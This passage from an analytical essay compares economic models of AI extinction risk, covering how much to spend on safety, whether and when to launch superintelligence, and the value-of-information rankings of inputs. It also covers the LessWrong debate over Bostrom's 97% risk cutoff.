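Effectiveness has to be averaged differently, because it determines how quickly returns diminish. If people spend a share s of GDP, the part of the removable risk that remains is (1 − ξ)^(10s). Averaged over Jones's range for ξ, the rate at which this falls as s rises is very nearly 10.1/(1 + 10s)². The planner spends until the expected benefit equals the utility of the lost consumption:

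0.61 × 10.1/(1 + 10s)² = 1/(1 − s)²

Taking square roots gives 1 + 10s = 2.48 × (1 − s), so s is 11.9%. The drop from the baseline's 15.8% is due entirely to uncertainty about ξ. If the number of years also varies, as in Jones's simulation, the results can be compared directly with his averages.

| Case | Average of the best shares (Jones) | Single best share |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 8.1% | 10.6% |
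| Some weight on future people | 18.4% | 24% |
| Risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 27% |

The single share is higher because spending too little can lose more than spending too much. If safety work turns out to be useless, each dollar spent on it is lost, but if the risk is high and the work is effective, each dollar not spent can mean forgoing several dollars of benefit. At 8.1% of GDP, another dollar of spending would still have an expected benefit of about $1.40.

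The results above use Jones's rule as he wrote it. Under the corrected rule, which counts all ten years of cost, the comparison reverses. The single best share is zero because even the first dollar returns only 58 cents on average, while the average of the best shares is positive because some spending is still worthwhile in about 18% of draws. If the risk ranges up to 10%, the single best share under the corrected rule is 6.4%.

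Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, found errors like this in the DICE model. Averaging the best policies could give the wrong direction for uncertainty's effect and could also produce contradictory advice, such as cutting emissions more while spending less on cutting them.

One remedy is to choose the policy with the highest expected welfare across all the draws, as in the calculation above, but that still commits the planner to one plan. Lemoine and Rudik prefer a rule that lets the planner respond to new information, although it is much harder to compute.

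### An unknown hazard

Averaging is harder when the danger lasts for years, because survival is evidence of a low hazard. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, an average of 1.05%.

| Years | Chance of survival | Chance if the hazard were 1.05% | Chance that survivors face the low hazard | Average hazard for survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 55% | 0.96% |
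| 40 | 71% | 66% | 68% | 0.71% |
| 100 | 52% | 35% | 87% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 42% | 12% | 98% | 0.14% |

The 40-year figure is the average of 96% survival under the low hazard and 45% under the high one. It exceeds 66% because most of the losses under the high hazard come early. The surviving worlds are then mostly low-hazard ones, so their average hazard is lower.

In Jones's first model, accounting for uncertainty about the hazard can greatly change the recommendation. With log utility and 10% growth, a planner who used the average hazard would run the AI for 35 years. A planner who considered both possible hazards would run it for 940 years, because the expected hazard for survivors falls faster than the value of their lives rises. The total chance of extinction over those 940 years is 80%. With γ at 2, the planner stops so early that survival provides almost no evidence about the hazard,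 and accounting for uncertainty lengthens the run only from 4.1 years to 4.4.

The long run is hard to defend because even after forty safe years, there would still be a 32% chance that the hazard was 2% all along, and the planner can get evidence only by taking the risk.

### What a flat distribution assumes

A flat distribution assumes that very small risks are unlikely, even though it looks neutral. Jones's, which runs from 0 to 2%, puts only a 5% chance on an extinction risk below 0.1%. Suppose a modeller instead spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the risk, from 0.01% to 2%, so that each doubling is equally likely. The average risk then falls from 1% to 0.38%, although the top of the range is the same. With the danger ten years away, the single best share under Jones's rule falls from 11.9% to 4.5%.

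An input's calculated importance also depends on the range the modeller chose for it. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) examines this problem in general. If Jones had let the risk vary only between 0.5% and 1.5%, its first-order index in the example above would have been 15% instead of 36%. A modeller who is overconfident about an input will therefore underestimate how much it matters.

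Jones also assumes that the inputs can be drawn independently, but a very dangerous AI might be one that research can do little to make safe. If the share of risk that research can remove fell steadily from 100% to zero as the risk rose from zero to 2%, the single best share to spend would be 8.5% instead of 11.9%. If the largest dangers were instead the easiest to remove, it would be 14.5%. The standard ways of estimating Sobol' indices can't handle related inputs, according to Kozlova and Yeomans, though newer methods can.

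If nobody trusts any of the distributions, Lashkari suggests ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the action with the best outcome under the worst plausible probabilities. The advice then depends on what the planner treats as uncertain. A planner who doubts only the size of the risk assumes it is 2% and spends 23.2% of GDP on safety. If the planner also allows for the possibility that spending removes no risk at all, that becomes the worst case, and the planner spends nothing.

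Another approach is to limit regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the one a fully informed planner would have made. Gan used this method, with 13 descriptions of safety research, to find that a regulator loses little by not knowing how productive the research is. As long as safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, the regulator knows in advance what each rule will cost customers, and the ranking of the affordable rules hardly changes. (Gan's guarantees for risk limits are stricter, since they have to hold at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out.)

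### What is worth finding out

An input can cause most of the spread in a model's output and still not be worth studying. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, notes that variance may not equate to uncertainty about the best decision. For medical decisions, Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, recommend instead measuring how much the expected result would improve if the choice were made after learning an input's true value. The improvement is zero if no possible value would change the choice.

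The principle also applies to checking models. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) calculates that, in a project with 100 radiographs, further testing of a model would be worth at most £5,107, and in some cases nothing, even though the model is imperfect.

The next table shows this measure for Jones's simulation, with the danger fixed at ten years away. Each entry is the total amount Americans would gain from learning the exact value of one input before setting the budget.

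| Input | Jones's rule | Counting all ten years of cost | Same, with risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | $760 billion | $9 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| Removable share | $760 billion | $9 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| Fraction removed by a year's GDP | $560 billion | $230 billion | $4.4 trillion |
| Value of life | $150 billion | Nothing | $1.1 trillion |

The value of life ranks last in every column, although economists have studied it far more than the other inputs. In the middle column, the planner would spend nothing without learning more. Learning that safety work is very effective would change that, but even the highest value of life in Jones's range would not. These sums are upper limits because no study will measure any of the inputs exactly.

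The inputs rank differently for the decision whether to build. The baseline is Jones's gamble with γ at 2, growth of 10%, a year of life worth six years of consumption and an average extinction risk of 5%. One input at a time then has two equally likely values, taken roughly from the published range.

| Input | Two possible values | Gain from learning it, as a share of welfare without AI |
|---|---|---|
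| One-time extinction risk | 0.4% or 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 1.5 or 3 | 1.6% |
| Value of a life-year (v) | 4.5 or 7.7 | 0.6% |
| Growth with AI | 3.5% or 15% | 0.3% |
| Effect of AI on the death rate | None or halved | 0.1% |

(The entry for γ assumes that a 1% gain in welfare matters equally under both values.)

Whether AI halves the death rate (last row) moves the cutoff more than anything else in the table, from 4.9% to 29%. Yet at a 5% risk, learning this in advance is worth very little, because an even chance of the benefit is enough to justify building, and the planner would lose very little by building if the benefit never came. At a 20% risk, the same information would be worth 6.4% of welfare, while learning γ, v or growth would be worth nothing, because none of their values in the table could justify building.

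So the extinction risk deserves the most research, followed by the effectiveness of safety work for anyone setting a budget. The value of life and the growth rate are less urgent. Medical benefits become a higher priority if the risk looks much higher than 5%. Knowing γ would help in deciding whether to build, but no study of present-day incomes can determine its value.

Any answers are useful only if they come while people can still act on them. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that restraint today preserves the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Without that option, even perfect information about the danger would not change whether people face it.

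## Why published models reach opposite recommendations

With relative risk aversion (γ) set to 2, the planner in Jones's build-or-leave model refuses a 5% risk of extinction. Bostrom's paper on timing finds, in its simplest comparison, that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy whenever that risk is below 97%. Disagreements about facts and values explain much of the gap between the published models, but the models are also built to answer different questions.

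| Model | Question | Whose welfare counts | Benefit | Baseline | Form of risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024 | Build AI or never build it? | Everyone, present and future | Faster growth, perhaps longer lives | 2% growth, no extinction risk | One gamble at adoption | Build if the risk is below 4.9% (γ = 2), or 29% if AI halves mortality |
| Jones, 2025 | How much to spend on safety? | People alive today | Lower extinction risk | AI arrives whatever people spend | One gamble in about ten years | Usually at least 1% of GDP a year |
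| Growiec and Prettner | How much risk to accept for fast growth, and what to pay to avoid it? | Humanity, with later years discounted | 30% growth after an AI takeover | 1.75% growth under human control | One gamble, a known date or a lasting hazard | Accept almost no risk and invest far more in safety |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How fast should technology advance? | Everyone, present and future | Income, and the safety it pays for | Existing dangers persist if progress stops | State and transition hazards | Keep advancing, often faster |
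| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast should each sector adopt AI? | Everyone in the economy | Productivity | Sectors keep their older technology | Misuse of unknown severity | Adopt gradually |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Whether and when to launch superintelligence? | People alive today | Longer and better lives | People keep dying at ordinary rates | One gamble at launch | Launch fairly soon, often after a short pause |
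| Gan, 2026 | How to limit both danger and delay? | Customers, with risk reported separately | AI services | A full-speed takeoff with a 75% risk | State and step hazards | Do safety research first, then develop AI up to a year late |

### Different questions with compatible answers

A government could follow most of this advice at once. It could pay for safety research, make AI companies do that research before they build stronger systems, and let each industry adopt AI gradually. Medicine and energy technology could keep advancing in the meantime. The government would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough to build frontier AI.

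Gan's plan of learning first and developing later leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. His model can't determine whether that is acceptable because he doesn't convert the risk and the customers' losses into a common unit. If losing control of AI means extinction, Jones's planner rejects the plan when the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% but accepts it when the limit is 29%. Bostrom's planner would favor the plan because it would raise each person's chance of surviving the takeoff from 25% to 92%, against a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes during the extra year.

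A planner deciding when to launch and one deciding whether to build can also agree for years before they disagree. Suppose the launch risk is 40% today and falls by a relative 10% a year. Neither planner launches now. Under the simple timing rule, the first planner, who counts ordinary deaths, launches after about seven years, when the risk is 20%. The second, who has a 4.9% cutoff, refuses for another 14 years. But if AI will halve the death rate, the second planner's cutoff is 29% and the disagreement disappears, because the timing rule waits for a lower risk than that.

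### From 4.9% to 97%

The next table goes from the cautious figure to the hasty one by changing one assumption at a time and keeping the earlier changes. The first four cutoffs are Jones's. The next two come from applying his formula to people alive today, and the last matches Bostrom's.

| Assumption changed | Risk cutoff | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: γ = 2, AI raises growth to 10% | 4.9% | |
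| AI also halves the death rate | 29% | Fact |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 30% | Fact |
| The planner discounts future welfare much less | 91% | Value |
| Only people alive today count | 36% | Value |
| The planner doesn't discount at all | 52% | Value |
| AI extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, instead of from 100 to 200 | 97% | Fact |

The first jump, from 4.9% to 29%, occurs because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the welfare gained from longer lives. Infinite consumption adds only one percentage point, since 10% growth already brings people close to that ceiling.

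The 91% and 97% cutoffs have almost opposite justifications. In the 91% case, if births and deaths would balance at 1% a year without AI, people alive today account for less than 5% of the discounted years of life that a successful AI would bring. The rest belong to people not yet born, to whom Bostrom's comparison gives no weight. Leaving them out of Jones's calculation lowers the cutoff to 36%, and raising it above 90% again requires both an undiscounted future and far longer lives.

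### Why patience can favour either side

In the fourth row, Jones lowers ρ − b (time preference less births) from 1% to −0.45%. The planner then gives far more weight to later years. One might expect such a planner to avoid any risk of extinction, and that is what happens if AI doesn't lengthen lives. The cutoff for an AI that brings infinite consumption is then

1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

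where v is the value of a life-year, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate, which includes mortality. With γ at 2 and v at 6, the first fraction is one-seventh. The second is a half when r is 2%, but it shrinks toward zero as r does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI only improves the decades before that. A patient planner cares less about those decades and more about the endless future that extinction would destroy.

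A lower death rate also raises the value of every later year, because more people are alive to enjoy it. Under Jones's original discounting, halving mortality cuts r from 2% to 1.5% and makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. With less discounting, the same half-point cut lowers r from 0.55% to 0.05% and makes the stream worth 11 times as much.

| ρ − b | Cutoff if mortality stays the same | Cutoff if AI halves mortality |
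|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.25% | 3.9% | 68% |
| −0.45% (Jones's less discounting) | 3.1% | 91% |
| −0.5% | 2.9% | Any risk short of certainty |

The 91% therefore depends on Jones's choice of −0.45%. He chose that value to keep the totals finite, since at −0.5% the future with AI becomes infinitely valuable. The table supports his general point that patience can favour a gamble on longer lives, but it gives little reason to prefer 91% to 68%.

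### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, not to Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day without it. He takes a global life expectancy of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30, which leaves the average person roughly 40 years. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties, around 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

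If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. Even Bostrom's formula rejects a launch that is almost certain to kill everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe it would be in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree with him about the facts as well as about whose lives to count.

The cutoff remains large under much less optimistic assumptions about medicine. If people gained only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. With a 10% chance of the 1,400-year lifespan and no gain otherwise, it would be 77%, and with a 1% chance it would be 25%. The same arithmetic applies if the treatment is certain to work but reaches only 1% of people, although the other 99% would then be risking their lives without any benefit.

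Discounting matters more. If people discount later years at 3%, the 97% falls to 44%. This is consistent with Bostrom's timing results at that rate, in which a planner who expects no progress on safety launches if the risk is 20% but never launches if it is 50%.

It also shows that the interests of different age groups conflict. At a 3% discount rate, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while someone with 70 years left should accept at most 31%. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the optimal delay before launch.

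All these figures depend on the assumption that extra years stay valuable however many a person has had. Under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, living much beyond 70 adds little, so the gain would come mostly from better lives and fewer early deaths. He rejects that view, partly because more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

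### Objections to Bostrom's result

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed to a footnote that treats the risk as the expected share of people who die. Read that way, the comparison also favours killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% a 1,400-year life. Bostrom replied that the comparison shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that it omits fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance. The reply is fair, but it means the 97% figure can't be used as advice.

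The declining value of extra years would not by itself change the result much. If a life were worth the square root of its length, the cutoff would still be 83%.

Leaving out future generations makes a much bigger difference. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom and Amodei. He finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Bostrom answers on the forum that he doesn't endorse this standpoint all things considered. He regards it as one of several ethical views that each get some weight in a "moral parliament", and says he left the view that counts future people for later work.

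Suppose humanity would survive without AI, and each person values humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as some number of extra years of their own life. If that number is 1,400, the cutoff for acceptable risk halves to 49%. It falls to 12% at 10,000 years and to 5% at about 26,000. So a person can care a great deal about future generations and still accept a risk far above Jones's 4.9%.

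The weight has a larger effect on timing, because waiting reduces each person's life expectancy by relatively little. Another commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model on the assumption that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk at launch works out to 6%, down from 19%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.4%.

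Häggström objects partly to Bostrom's presentation, accusing him of making bold claims in favour of haste and retreating to the narrow standpoint when challenged. A commenter called habryka made the same criticism, and argued that the standpoint would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality. The formula partly supports that argument. A generation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 1,400 years, and 40 years left otherwise, would accept an extinction risk of 3.3%. That is far from gambling everything, but if 25 generations in a row had taken that risk, the chance of extinction would have been 57%.

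Bostrom and habryka also disagreed about how governments weigh the future. Bostrom thought governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they count all possible future people equally, and he cited the debts they leave behind. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, and argued that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A third commenter, who defended Bostrom, cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This evidence suggests that most people give future people some weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should have.

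The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote on the forum that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. He put the wish for the world not to end outside the scope of the paper. This is a real gap, because the paper is supposed to cover the interests of existing people, and they have that wish.

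Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, though one would be easy to run. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom partly addresses this in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that the patient makes the final decision in the surgery analogy, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform that decision whoever makes it. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result.

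Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. The commenter cousin_it fears that powerful people will align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Adding a 1% chance of living 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, would lower Bostrom's cutoff only from 97% to 95%. If those years were ten times as bad, the cutoff would fall to 86%.

Other commenters asked why the paper puts no probability on longer lives without superintelligence. An even chance that ordinary medicine would reach the 1,400-year lifespan in time for people alive today would lower the cutoff to 49%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer wait. But he thinks that longevity research has been slow and that few people want to be frozen.

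### What the cautious models leave out

The welfare comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)* includes gains in consumption but not longer lives. Longer lives could overturn the paper's cautious result, although Growiec and Prettner write that only unbounded utility could do so. If AI cut the death rate by half a percentage point, as in Jones's example, and births stayed the same, the paper's 0.28% cutoff would rise to about 17%.

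Jones's 4.9% has the same omission, and it also assumes a planner acting for people who consume as much as the average American. He notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. In his formula, the γ = 2 cutoff is 10% for people who consume half the American average and 2.4% for people who consume twice that average. Since most of the world is much poorer than the United States, a planner acting for everyone in the world would be less cautious, although the formula becomes unreliable at very low incomes.

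Both models also leave out the other extinction dangers that a successful AI might remove.

Other omissions make these models too permissive. Growiec and Prettner count only the risk of an AI takeover, leaving out accidents and deliberate misuse. Jones's planner treats extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. These factors are harder to quantify than longer lives, which may be partly why the published figures omit them.

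### Which disagreements are about values

For each pair of models below, the table gives the disagreement that does most to separate them.

| Models | Main disagreement | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones (4.9%) and Bostrom | Will AI make people live much longer? | Fact |
| Jones (91%) and Bostrom | Do people who are not yet born count? | Value |
| Jones and Growiec and Prettner | How much consumption would people give up for a year of life? | Fact, about people's preferences |
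| Jones and Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Is the world safe if progress stops? | Fact |
| Jones and Acemoglu and Lensman | Does a more productive AI do more damage? | Fact |
| Bostrom and Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Do the lives of people alive today matter most, or humanity's long-run survival? | Value |
| Bostrom and Gan | Can people safely hold and study a nearly finished AI? | Fact |
| Gan and Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Does safety come mainly from time spent on research, or from wealth and new technology? | Fact |
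| Gan and Acemoglu and Lensman | Would people survive the first serious harm and learn from it? | Fact |

Better evidence could in principle narrow most of these disagreements, but not the two about values. Counting people not yet born doesn't always favour the gamble. If births fell along with deaths, Jones's cutoff would return to 4.9%, while Bostrom's planner would still accept a 97% risk, because the people who gain the years are already alive.

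Two people who agree on every fact can still choose very different launch times because their values differ. An older timing model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching with the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the earlier example where the launch risk falls by 10% a year, a planner who cares only about humanity's survival waits until the risk is 1%, while a person who cares only about their own survival launches at 20%.

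Binder draws a worrying conclusion from this. Suppose a selfish developer has a system with a 30% risk and won't launch it until the risk is below 20%. If safety researchers then share a method that halves the risk to 15%, the developer launches at once instead of keeping the system switched off for several more years.
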